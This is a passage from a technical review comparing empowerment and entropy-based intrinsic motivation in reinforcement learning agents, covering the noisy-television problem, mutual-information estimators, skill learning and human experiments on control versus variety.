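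If noise is harmless, this reason to avoid it disappears. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also trained simulated four-legged robots in an arena with one noisy half. At each step in that half, noise raised or lowered each of 27 numbers describing the robot's posture and motion by a fixed percentage. With 1% noise, robots with β = 0 showed no significant preference for either half. With 5% or 7%, they stayed away from the noisy half, where they could fall more easily. A higher β again made the noisy half more attractive. The entropy bonus was the same at 1% as at 7% because each number still had two equally likely values, and entropy depends on the number of outcomes and their probabilities, not on how far apart they are.

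### Empowerment agents in the same worlds

The runs with empowerment agents used the ordinary grid and cart, without the noisy regions. In the grid, the empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. At each step it moved to the reachable state with the highest five-step empowerment. It kept moving between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many cells. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms.

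On the cart, the empowerment agent used three-step empowerment and held each action for ten time steps, for a horizon of 0.6 seconds. It kept the pole close to upright with constant small corrections. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side over a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The only randomness in the empowerment agent's behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment, so a better estimate would have made it more predictable.

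They conclude that empowered agents tend to stay near states with high empowerment "without producing diverse behavioral repertoires". This accurately describes the runs, but the runs cannot show what an empowerment agent would do in the noisy room, because they took place in a world without noise, where the residual entropy is zero and adding or subtracting it makes no difference.

### Where the monotony comes from

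The two kinds of agent differed in how far ahead they looked as well as in what they maximized. In the grid, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead, while the occupancy agent's discount factor of 0.99 gave considerable weight to events 100 steps away. An agent with a short horizon has little reason to cross into another room. The difference in horizon explains the cart results less easily, because the occupancy agent's discount factor there was 0.98, which corresponds to a horizon of about 50 time steps, or one second. That is not much longer than the empowerment agent's 0.6 seconds.

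The empowerment agents were also greedy, always taking the best next step. Planning would help them cross low-empowerment states to reach better ones, but would not make their behavior more varied once they arrived. If the reward depends only on the state, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. An agent that planned to maximize its total empowerment could therefore find the best state within reach and stay there. Chung and colleagues' hopper did something similar when it planned ahead and settled into a crouch.

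Subtracting the residual entropy isn't to blame either. In both of these worlds, every action on the occupancy agent's list leads to a different next state. Anyone who sees the next state can therefore tell which action the agent took, and the mutual information for one step is

I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s).

This is the score that the occupancy agent receives when β = 0. The lively agent in these runs was therefore maximising its realised one-step influence, summed over the future. Both agents used mutual information, but the empowerment agent looked for places where it could have a lot of influence, while the occupancy agent exerted influence all the time.

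The agents' behavior was monotonous because they scored each state by what they could do there, but didn't draw their actions from the action distribution that produced the score. An agent that did would move around a lot. The agents in these experiments instead went to a high-scoring state and stayed there.

Whether monotony is a fault depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a pole kept upright doesn't need varied movement, but unpredictability may help an animal. In a simulation of a mouse and a cat, the occupancy agent circled an obstacle about equally often in both directions to lure the cat away from the food. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The mouse gained nothing by varying its route, because the simulated cat didn't learn from experience. Variation might help against a cat that could learn to wait along the mouse's usual route.

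Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also object that empowerment is not additive over time. On the open grid with five moves, for example, two steps give 3.70 bits of empowerment, less than twice the 2.32 bits for one step. Occupancy counts different routes to the same cell separately, so two steps give 4.64 bits.

Measuring influence over the whole path does not always solve the problem, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show with an example. The first action leads by chance to one of two states. In one state the agent chooses between two further actions with equal probability, and in the other it always takes a third action. The mutual information between all the actions and the whole path is then 1 bit higher than the sum over the separate steps. The extra bit reflects the agent's response to chance rather than its influence, because the second action is correlated with the state the agent reached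 but did not put it there.

### One principle with different constraints

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference are all ways of maximising some entropy under a constraint. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

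In the empowerment formula, the agent maximises the variety of its future observations, and the residual entropy acts as a constraint that keeps them controllable. An active inference agent spreads its expected states as widely as it can within the range that is normal under its model of itself, such as a healthy body temperature. Maximum occupancy seems to have no constraint, since both of its terms reward entropy.

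Kiefer looks for a hidden constraint in how the simulations represent death. They treat it as a state with zero entropy, but a real body decays after it dies, and its parts can end up in far more arrangements than before. Other things being equal, an agent that seeks entropy should therefore find death attractive. The simulated agent avoids death only because the modeller has separated its actions from the rest of the world and decided that a dead agent has no actions.

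This argument applies to the residual entropy but not to the action entropy. Suppose a decaying body moves at random among 1,024 equally likely states at each step, which gives 10 bits. A living agent with nine actions and no noise has at most 3.17 bits. Dying would give the higher score with α = β = 1, but with β = 0 the dead agent would score zero regardless of how its body moved. Setting β to zero has some of the effect of the constraint that Kiefer describes, because the score then includes only variety that comes from the agent.

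The unification keeps the difference between control and variety, but puts it in the constraint. An agent that walks into the noisy room and one that walks out can both be maximising entropy under constraints, so predicting which way an agent will go still requires knowing whether its constraint penalises outcomes the agent cannot control. Kiefer recognises this when he discusses a negative β, which brings the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) close to empowerment but which he calls "a departure from the spirit of MOP".

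Kiefer also disputes one of the 2024 results, in which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that an active inference agent in a fully visible world has an optimal policy without randomness. He replies that other versions of active inference also maximise the entropy of the agent's plans. He gives the simulations little weight in this comparison because the agents could see everything and β was usually zero.

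### When the agent cannot see the food

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, removed one of these limitations. Their agent moves on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source becomes empty with probability 0.2, and an empty one refills with the same probability. The agent knows these rules, but it can see whether a source is full only from that source's cell. Elsewhere, its readings of the source are random, with full and empty equally likely. It therefore keeps a belief, the probability that each source is full, and chooses its actions based on its position, energy and beliefs.

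These beliefs soon go out of date. After the agent leaves a full source, the probability that the source is full drops to 0.8 after one step and 0.68 after two. After eight steps, the time it takes to walk to the other corner, the probability is 0.51, so the agent knows almost nothing about whether the source it left is full.

The occupancy agent, again with β = 0, kept travelling between the two sources. When it had more than about 15 of its maximum 30 units of energy, it spread its choices over many actions, and below that level it went more directly to food. The active inference agent had an adjustable setting for how consistently it took the best action. At high settings it lived long but stayed near one source. At a setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, it switched sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent.

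The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that it looked only five steps ahead, while the sources are eight steps apart. A ten-step horizon would have been long enough, but they judged that it would take too much computation. This run therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent that seeks control would visit both sources if it could look far enough ahead.

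Uncertainty about the food also gives β a new role, although the simulations did not test it. The residual entropy in this version covers the agent's next belief as well as its next position and energy. Suppose the agent is about to step onto a source that is equally likely to be full or empty. The step will reveal which, but the agent cannot predict the result, so the step has 1 bit of residual entropy. A positive β would reward the agent for going to look. The meaningless readings elsewhere would earn it nothing, because it knows they are meaningless and so doesn't change its beliefs.

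But the agent could also gain entropy by staying on a source and watching it. The source switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 at each step, which gives 0.72 bits of residual entropy per step. In the simplest version of this world, the agent's actions don't affect these switches.

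## Learning agents in front of an uncontrollable screen

The simulated agents in the noisy room knew the rules of their world, including where their actions would have no effect. A learning agent has only a record of what it saw, what it did and what came next. In that record, the surprise of opening a new door looks like the surprise of television static, even though the agent can learn what is behind the door and there is nothing to learn from the static. Rewards that encourage exploration differ mainly in how they treat the static.

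### Three rewards for watching television

A common reward for exploration is prediction error. The agent trains a model q(s′|s,a) of what its actions lead to, and its reward is the model's surprise at what happens, −log₂ q(s′|s,a). If the true probabilities are p, the average reward is

average of −log₂ q(s′|s,a) = H(S′|A,s) + D(p‖q),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise that comes from the model's mistakes. Learning can bring D down to zero, but it leaves the residual entropy untouched. An agent with a perfect model therefore receives exactly the quantity that empowerment subtracts. In front of static with a million random dots, it gets a million bits per frame for ever. Other measures of error have the same flaw. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, the best prediction for every dot is ½, and the squared error stays at ¼ per dot however long the agent watches.

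Another reward is based on the entropy of visited states. The agent estimates how often it has visited each state and receives a bonus of −log₂ p(s), so rarer states give a larger bonus. Over a long run, the average bonus is the entropy of the visited states. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* relates this entropy to the predictive entropy of single steps by H(S′) = H(S′|S) + I(S;S′). The last term is variety the agent could have foreseen from its present state, so the bonus counts foreseeable changes as well as surprises.

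The remaining candidate reward is a learned estimate of the mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. The table compares the three rewards, in bits per step, for an agent that has sat in front of one screen for a long time, has learned everything it can, and chooses its actions at random.

| Screen | Prediction error | Entropy of visited states | Mutual information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
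| Sixteen pictures in random order, dead buttons | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A film of 1,024 different frames on a loop, dead buttons | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Eight buttons, each with its own still picture | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One button that jumps to any of 32 channels at random, pressed half the time | 2.5 | 5 | 0.90 |

The best screen for an agent depends on its reward. An agent rewarded for prediction error does best with the channel button, because pressing it at every step yields 5 bits per step. One rewarded for the entropy of visited states prefers the film, and one rewarded for mutual information prefers the eight still pictures.

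An agent that seeks mutual information may also get stuck, on a switch with many settings. To prevent this, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy and making its movements noisy when the supply runs low. The agent's empowerment then falls unless it leaves the switch and recharges.

### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues implemented the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent received rewards for reaching the goal and for prediction error. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

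The researchers measured prediction error with either random features of the image or features trained to infer the agent's last action. Features trained on actions should ignore a screen that has nothing to do with the agent. They did not protect the agent from the screen here, probably because the picture changed when the agent pressed the button. The button resembles the gamble because the agent controlled when the channel changed but not which channel came up. An agent that pressed it at every step would have no realised influence.

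Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, changes what the agent has to predict. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce the list, and its error is the reward. Since the fixed network always produces the same list for the same picture, the order of the pictures no longer matters. The reward for 32 channels fades once the agent has seen them all often enough. Static with a million dots never repeats a frame, so its reward fades only if the second network learns a rule that also covers new frames. The method rewards novelty, which fades whether or not the agent has any control.

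Another alternative is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error rather than the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static once its model has stopped improving. It also has no lasting reason to stay with a working remote control.

### Guessing the action from its result

Estimating mutual information directly is hard because the agent would have to model every possible future picture. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains how to avoid this by working backwards, using the symmetry of mutual information:

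I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s).

The agent knows H(A|s), because it knows the probabilities with which it chooses its own actions. H(A|S′,s) is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who has seen the result. To estimate it, one trains a second model, q(a|s,s′), to guess the action from the states before and after it. The average surprise of this guesser is the true uncertainty plus a penalty for its mistakes, just as with prediction error:

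average of −log₂ q(a|s,s′) = H(A|S′,s) + D.

D is now the average divergence between the true probabilities of the actions and the guesser's. Putting the guesser's surprise in place of the true uncertainty therefore subtracts too much, by exactly D, and the result is a lower bound:

I(A;S′|s) ≥ average of [ log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ p(a|s) ].

The expression in brackets can serve as a reward after each step. On a grid, guessing the move is easy for the guesser because only one move leads from a cell to a particular neighbour, while a forward model must spread probability over up to four neighbours.

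With eight working buttons pressed at random, −log₂ p(a|s) is 3 bits. A guesser that always identifies the button scores 3 bits. One that assigns the right button a probability of only ½ scores 3 − 1 = 2 bits, and one that cannot tell the pictures apart scores zero. An overconfident guesser that assigns the right button a probability of 1/16 scores −1 bit. The remote control works equally well in all four cases, so a weak guesser can produce a score of zero or less even when the buttons control the screen.

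Training can make this worse. If the guesser fails to recognise the effects of some actions, the agent gets little reward for those actions and may stop trying them, which leaves the guesser even fewer examples to learn from.

On average, the estimate cannot overstate the agent's control when it is computed on fresh experience. A frame of static carries no information about which button the agent pressed, so no guesser can do better than the agent's own action probabilities, which give a score of zero. On its training data, however, a large network could memorise which button preceded each frame, since no two frames of static are alike, and would then appear to detect 3 bits of control.

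The bound also needs the right comparison. A popular way to estimate mutual information is to train a network to distinguish real combinations of state, action and future state from false ones. Programmers often make the false ones by shuffling the future states in a batch of data. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this estimates the wrong quantity, because the shuffled states come from anywhere the agent has been and not only from the futures of its present state. The estimate becomes

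I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S).

The extra term rewards any future that is predictable from the present. The looped film would score 10 bits even though the viewer has no influence on it, and the random pictures would still score zero. A method that ignores static therefore does not necessarily measure control.

An agent can also get credit for noise by copying it. In another example from the same paper, a dealer draws random cards and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, the mutual information between the waves and the final stack is 10 bits, yet the robot has no more influence than the viewer who pressed a dead remote control in time with the schedule. When actions can respond to events, a corrected score can count only how unpredictable each action is to someone who knows what the robot has just seen. The copying robot then scores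 zero. This score is not a mutual information and can be negative. If the dealer removes each card after the robot has seen it, the score is −1 bit per card.

### From actions to skills

Scores for single steps can miss control that several actions exert together. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, then presses one again. The screen stays blank after the first press and lights up after the second only if the agent pressed different buttons. If the agent presses at random and remembers nothing, neither press alone gives any information about the screen. The one-step scores add up to zero, even though the two presses together determine the result and so provide 1 bit of information about it.

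The number of action sequences soon becomes unmanageable, so most learning methods use skills. A skill is a label z that the agent draws at the start and keeps while it acts. The agent's policy depends on both the current state and the label, so each label comes to represent a different behaviour. A second model then predicts the label from a later state, and the bound has the same form as before, with z in place of a. Training improves these predictions and also pushes the policy towards behaviours whose results are easy to tell apart.

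Such a method trains one set of skills to increase their actual influence on future states. This influence falls short of capacity if there are too few labels, because K labels carry at most log₂ K bits, or if training never discovers a useful behaviour. A high score on fresh data is good evidence of control, but a low score may mean that the place offers little control, that the skills are poor or that the guesser is inaccurate.

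Fixing the probabilities of the labels can also keep them from reaching the full empowerment. Ji and colleagues prove this with the safe action and the gamble, where two equally likely labels fall slightly short. Five equally likely labels would reach it, with two of them assigned to the gamble. Ji and colleagues also show that a label drawn evenly from a continuous range reaches the empowerment in general, because the policy can assign any share of the range to each behaviour.

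They also interpret capacity in terms of repeated attempts. For each outcome, they compare the average number of attempts needed to reach it when the agent draws a new skill every time with the number needed when it sticks to the most suitable skill. With four reliable buttons, reaching a given picture takes four random presses on average but only one press of the right button, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 2 bits. On a random screen with four pictures, it takes four attempts on average either way, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. They average this logarithm over the skills and the outcomes those skills produce, and capacity is the largest average that any set of skills can achieve.

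### Where capacity is high

Skills learned from one starting point give little information about the control available elsewhere. Ji and colleagues therefore computed capacity separately for every cell of several small grids, reading the future state at a random time whose average is set by a discount factor. They searched for extreme behaviours using 500 or 1,000 randomly chosen reward functions per starting state, then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the best probabilities for those behaviours.

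In a five-by-five grid with a key at the end of a hallway, an agent trained to seek high capacity picked up the key, which opens closed areas, and carried it to the middle of the room. On an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall, capacity was highest in the middle of each half when the opening was in a corner and the horizon was short. With a longer horizon, the peak moved to the opening, where the agent's choice of skill determines which half it will end up in.

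In these grids, the agent's moves never failed and nothing else moved. The experiments show where capacity is highest, but they did not compare it with any other measure. The variety of reachable states alone might have identified the same cells.

Ji and colleagues introduce noise in a small example without a learning agent. In the quiet situation, each of two skills always reaches its own target. In the noisy situation, each of three skills reaches its own target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. If the agent uses its skills equally often, the predictive entropy is 1 bit in the quiet situation and 1.58 bits in the noisy one. The residual entropy in the noisy situation is 1.02 bits, so the empowerment is 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit in the quiet one.

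The example is meant to show that more empowerment does not always make an agent better prepared for an unknown task. Suppose each target's reward is random with an average of zero, and the agent sees the rewards before choosing a skill. Under the paper's assumptions, its expected reward is about 0.80 in the quiet situation and 0.95 in the noisy one, even though its empowerment is higher in the quiet one. But this reversal depends on the scale of the rewards. The paper sets each reward's variance equal to the number of targets, which is 2 in the quiet situation and 3 in the noisy one. If the variance were 1 in both, the expected rewards would be 0.56 and 0.55, and the reversal would disappear.

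They also prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states and the same kind of random reward, the expected reward from the best skill is at least about half the mutual information, measured in natural units (one unit is about 1.44 bits). No similar bound holds in continuous worlds with smooth rewards. A thousand skills may lead to a thousand distinguishable points within a millimetre of one another, which gives nearly 10 bits of control over differences that hardly affect the reward.

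### Estimating control from old recordings

In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to estimate capacity from the large collections of recorded behaviour that robots and simulators produce, without letting the agent act. This is difficult because a recording shows what somebody did but not which skill they intended, and a new set of skills will lead to futures that nobody recorded.

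Their method uses a network to predict, for each of 50 skills, how likely the agent is to be in any given state at a random later time, on average about 100 steps ahead. The network learns from one recorded transition at a time. The chance of being in a state later equals a small chance that the agent is already there, plus the discounted chance of reaching it from the next state. Predictions can therefore pass from one recording to another, even if no single recording contains the whole route. The method also adjusts the skills so that their predicted futures overlap less, while a penalty keeps their actions close to the recorded ones. After training, the estimate is the mutual information between the skill and the predicted future state.

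This is the realised influence of the trained skills, meant to approximate capacity. It lacks the guarantee of the guesser's bound because the futures come from the learned model rather than the world, so errors in the model can make control look larger or smaller than it is.

Garg and colleagues checked the estimates by looking at maps, since nobody can compute the true values in these simulations. For a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at two junctions and lower in dead ends. When the ant shared an arena with a ball, it was highest around the ball. The estimate rose as the ant approached the ball, dropped when the ant kicked it away and rose again when the ant caught up. For a robot arm, the estimate rose as the gripper grasped a block but fell while the arm carried the block through the air, because the gripper had to stay closed.

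Only one of the mapped worlds, a maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, contained strong uncontrollable variation. Estimated empowerment collapsed at the teleporter entrances, whereas future-state entropy should rise there because an entrance leads to several possible places. This is the study's most direct evidence that the method separates control from variety.

Garg and colleagues did not include that maze in their comparison with other methods. They adapted four existing estimators to recorded data and mapped the estimates in the ant maze and the ball arena. Three of the estimators measured the mutual information between a recorded action and a later state, which is the influence actually exerted by whoever produced the recordings. One gave a reasonable but noisy map, one failed, and one produced almost unlimited values.

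The fourth estimator, adapted from a skill-learning method called DADS, gave values near its maximum almost everywhere. It assigns one of 15 labels to each recorded pair of a starting state and a later state, without using the actions. It could therefore label the pictures on a random screen and give a value of almost log₂ 15, or 3.91 bits, for "control". In effect, it measures the variety of futures up to a ceiling. A map of the teleporter maze from this estimator would have shown whether the new method handles noise better than a measure of variety does.

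Recorded data can also hide control that exists. In one collection of ball-arena recordings, the ant nearly always dribbled when it was near the ball. The map peaked at the ball when the penalty for departing from the recorded actions was 0.001, but was low there when the penalty was 0.01, even though the ball was just as easy to control. At the higher penalty, the agent dribbled under every skill, so a later state no longer indicated which skill it was using.

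Garg and colleagues then used the frozen estimates to guide agents that had to reach goals without intermediate rewards. Each action earned a bonus based on the highest empowerment anywhere in the same run, rather than a reward for every moment in a high-empowerment state, which could have kept the agent there. They compared agents with and without the bonus, using five random seeds for each of nine combinations of task and dataset. The bonus improved on the basic learning method in five combinations and made little difference in the other four. It also improved random network distillation in the arm, ant-maze and teleporter tasks. For each combination, the researchers tried several bonus weights and reported the best, and did the same for the rival exploration bonus.

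The teleporter maze was the only one of these tasks with strong randomness in the environment itself, and the bonus helped there with one dataset but not the other. The maze differs from the noisy television because a teleporter has a limited number of exits, so a reward for novelty fades once the agent has seen them. The noise in the robot-arm dataset labelled "noisy" is in the recorded actions, so it varies what the arm does without adding anything the arm could not control.

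### A causal model and a moving background

A learning agent might cope better with a distracting screen if it first learned what its actions can affect. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) combine a model of the world with a causal mask. The mask is a table of ones and zeros that records which parts of the present state and action influence which parts of the next state. Their system, ECL, trains an ordinary model that uses every variable and then learns the mask. It explores to improve the mask, and finally uses the model and the mask together to plan for particular tasks.

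When exploring, the agent is supposed to seek states where empowerment is higher under the masked model than under the ordinary one. In practice, Cao and colleagues drop two entropy terms from this difference and keep only the divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how much the models disagree. If both models had learned that eight buttons bring up eight different pictures, the divergence would be zero even though the agent had 3 bits of empowerment. The exploration reward therefore does not estimate control, although it may still lead the agent to informative data.

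For the final tasks, ECL adds a curiosity reward equal to the masked model's error minus the ordinary model's error. This partly solves the television problem. With log-loss, both errors contain the same residual entropy, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The agent gets no curiosity reward for watching static if both models predict it equally well, and gets one only where the mask has removed information useful for prediction.

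Cao and colleagues tested how well the system recovers causal links among simulated objects whose colours affect one another. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that were true. In the most densely connected case, ECL raised the score from 0.94 to 0.97 with one method of finding links and from 0.85 to 0.93 with another. A rival method, GRADER, reached 0.98. These scores measure how accurately the links were recovered, not how much influence the agent had.

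The tests that used camera images included variation that the agent could not control. In one, a second cart and pole moved on its own above the agent's. In another, a robot had to press a button to turn a television screen green while a video that it could not change played in the background. ECL earned a higher average return on this task than IFactor, an earlier causal method that uses the same image encoder.

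This shows that an agent can learn a useful form of control despite a distracting video, but not that empowerment was responsible. The reward for turning the screen green already indicated which picture mattered, and IFactor's encoder is designed to separate different kinds of variable in the image. None of the methods compared had future-state entropy as an objective, so the result does not show whether an agent with that objective would have watched the video instead.

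## Children and adults choosing between control and variety

Someone who prefers a dimmer to an ordinary light switch may want more control over the light, or may just enjoy seeing more levels of brightness. The preference alone isn't enough to tell which, because a reliable dimmer offers both more control and more variety. When every action has a predictable outcome, each extra outcome adds to both, so an experiment needs some randomness to separate them. For example, a dial that sets the brightness at random has as many possible outcomes as the dimmer but gives no control over them.

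In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison to introduce two experiments on whether people notice the difference between control and variety.

### The star machines

In the first experiment, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines on a screen. A narrator dragged stars into a big, medium or small slot, and the machine turned each one into a new star. In one machine, the size of the slot determined the size of the new star. Another produced the same size from every slot, and the third produced sizes at random. Each participant saw nine results per machine, and all the stars stayed on the screen so nobody had to remember them.

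The participants then had to make an extra small star, using a new extra small slot on each machine. 46% of children and 81% of adults correctly chose the machine whose slots determined the size, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Next, they had to make hats of particular sizes. Children picked a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%. Children used the random machine for only 23% of the hats, and adults for only 8%. Many participants also applied what they had learned about size to the brightness of light bulbs.

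These tasks show that people understood which machine they could control, but not that they value control for its own sake. Anyone who needs a small hat has a reason to use the machine that reliably makes one.

The last two questions came closer to measuring a preference. Yiu and colleagues asked participants which machine they would keep if they had to "work to make new things", and which they would keep to get more things to play with. The table shows the answers and the two quantities for each machine, assuming that someone uses the three slots equally often and that the random machine makes the three sizes equally often.

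| Machine | Predictive entropy (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slot determines size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random size | 1.58 | 0 | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

The paper reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose another one. The accompanying test statistic implies that 8 of the 120 adults, or 6.7%, chose it. The shares missing from the paper's text can likewise be calculated from its other statistics.

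The fairest test of control against variety compares the first machine with the third, because both have the same predictive entropy. Adults preferred the controllable machine by 90 to 8 for work and by 71 to 24 for play, so they favoured control even without a particular thing to make. Children preferred it by 39 to 16 for work but split 25 to 28 for play, which may mean that they liked all three machines equally or that many of them guessed.

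Yiu and colleagues call the machine with only one output "purely controllable". Its output is predictable, but it has zero empowerment, like the random machine, because the choice of slot makes no difference. Adults still preferred it to the random machine for work, by 22 to 8. Empowerment alone does not explain that preference, but a dislike of unpredictable results would.

The second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, combined control and randomness in each machine. In one machine, the slot determined a star's brightness while its size varied at random. In the other, the slot determined size while brightness varied at random. This time the participants dropped the stars into the slots themselves. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that let them control size. For brighter things, 71% of children and 88%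 of adults chose the one that let them control brightness.

Both machines can produce nine kinds of star. If all slots are used equally often, each machine has a predictive entropy of 3.17 bits and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. Each is a larger version of the example with two lamps, only one of which responds to its switch. The participants' choices show that most could tell which feature they controlled while another varied at random, but they cannot show a preference for control over variety, because the machines are equal on both measures.

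Yiu and colleagues compared people's choices with chance and with one another. They did not fit competing models based on entropy and empowerment, so their results cannot show how much weight people gave to each.

### Playing the machine or watching it

An older experiment shows how easily a test of control can also become a test of variety. In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) asked 24 students to choose between imaginary gambling rooms, each with two slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. In one kind of room, both machines gave the same colour 70% of the time and a second colour 30% of the time. In the other, the machines favoured different colours, so a player could influence the colour by switching machines.

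Mistry and Liljeholm measured control by instrumental divergence, which is how much the two machines' outcome probabilities differ. It equals the mutual information between choice and outcome when a player uses both machines equally often. It was zero in the first kind of room and 0.7 bits in the second, the same as the empowerment in each. When the expected winnings were equal, the students clearly preferred the second kind.

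The researchers held what they call outcome entropy constant at 0.88 bits, but this is the residual entropy. The predictive entropy rose from 0.88 bits in the first kind of room to 1.58 bits in the second, so the students might have preferred the greater variety of colours.

Mistry and Liljeholm recognised this problem and ran a second experiment with another 24 students. In some rooms the student played, and in others a computer alternated between the two machines, which kept the variety but removed the student's control. When students had to choose between playing in a room without control and watching the computer in a room with more variety, they showed no overall preference. This result alone is ambiguous, because a preference for variety could have cancelled out a preference for playing.

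A better comparison is between two rooms of the same kind, one where the student plays and one where the computer plays. Students' preference for playing over letting the computer play was stronger when the machines differed than when they were identical (p = 0.039). A general liking for playing would affect both pairs of rooms equally, and variety cannot explain the difference because the computer's room had as much of it. This is direct evidence that people treat control and variety as different things, although the sample was small and the effect modest.

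The experiment doesn't prove that control has value in itself. Being able to switch colours was useful because the value of the tokens changed during the game, sometimes after a student had already chosen a room.

### Fitting both quantities to people's play

The largest study of empowerment in people uses an online game, Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover up to 720 others. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed more than four million attempts by 29,493 players. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of further elements it can help to make. For example, the "human" element can help to make 83 others, while "alien" can help to make only one.

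Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the researchers trained neural networks on word meanings and parts of the game to estimate what a combination might produce. They compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choice better than a bonus for rarely used elements, with standardised effects of 0.38 and 0.22. In an experimental version with recognisable elements, the effect of empowerment was 0.30. It disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense words, which suggests that players used their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful.

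This study cannot separate control from variety, because the same combination always gives the same result. The rival predictor in the model was uncertainty about little-used elements, not future-state entropy.

In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) fit both entropy and empowerment to people's choices. In their first experiment, 40 adults had up to ten minutes to combine coloured objects and work out a hidden rule. In the second, 40 adults built objects by choosing features such as colour and shape, and tested them on a "blicket detector". The detector switched on 80% of the time for an object with all the right features and 20% of the time otherwise, so someone who knows the rule has at most 0.28 bits of control over the detector.

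Entropy in this study measures how evenly a person's exploration was spread over the possible states, while empowerment has its usual definition. The third predictor, information gain, was based on the novelty of a combination in the first experiment and on the expected reduction in uncertainty about the rule in the second. Correlations between predictors ranged from −0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from −0.02 to 0.12 in the second, so the model could estimate their effects separately.

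Empowerment predicted choices best in both experiments. A one-standard-deviation increase in empowerment multiplied the odds of choosing an action by 1.49 in the first experiment and 1.56 in the second. The corresponding figures were 1.12 and 1.36 for information gain, and 1.10 and 0.87 for entropy, so participants slightly favoured high-entropy actions in the first experiment and avoided them in the second. People whose choices had higher empowerment also did better on later questions about the rules, but entropy did not predict success in either experiment.

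This is the most direct support for empowerment over entropy as a description of human exploration, but it has two weaknesses. The participants were told to find a rule and could earn a bonus, which gave them a reason to choose informative, controllable tests. The published formula also gives one capacity for a whole set of actions, and the paper does not explain how to turn that capacity into a score for each action.

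Empowerment and entropy are harder to separate in a freer setting. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 26 children aged eight to twelve and 24 adults play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or visible score. They defined a state by what the player was facing and carrying and any improvement in the player's health or supplies, and computed entropy from how often the player had been in each state. They measured empowerment by calculating the one-step capacity of each state from the player's own record and adding up the results.

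Entropy and empowerment were both higher for players who achieved more in the game. They also rose together, though not linearly, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide early exploration and control later exploration.

The calculation could produce part of this pattern. A player who visits more states adds more terms to the empowerment total, so variety raises the score for control. Sparse records can also make chance results look like control. If someone presses each of two disconnected buttons once, and a screen that changes at random happens to show two different pictures, the capacity estimated from that record is 1 bit, although the true capacity is zero. The study relates both quantities to progress in the game, so it does not show which one players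 used when choosing an action.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020), compared the behaviour of artificial agents in four games with recordings of people. An agent's similarity to people correlated more strongly with the entropy of the images it saw (0.89) than with its empowerment (0.66), which here meant realised influence. But similarity was measured as the overlap between the sets of images seen by the agent and the people, so seeing more images tends to help an agent score well. The study did not model people's choices.

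### People in a noisy room

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested people with something close to a noisy television. The 57 adults clicked on discs to move from picture to picture in search of a goal that paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. At one point on the way, a disc led at random to one of 50 extra pictures. From each of these, one disc led back to the main path and the other two to another random picture.

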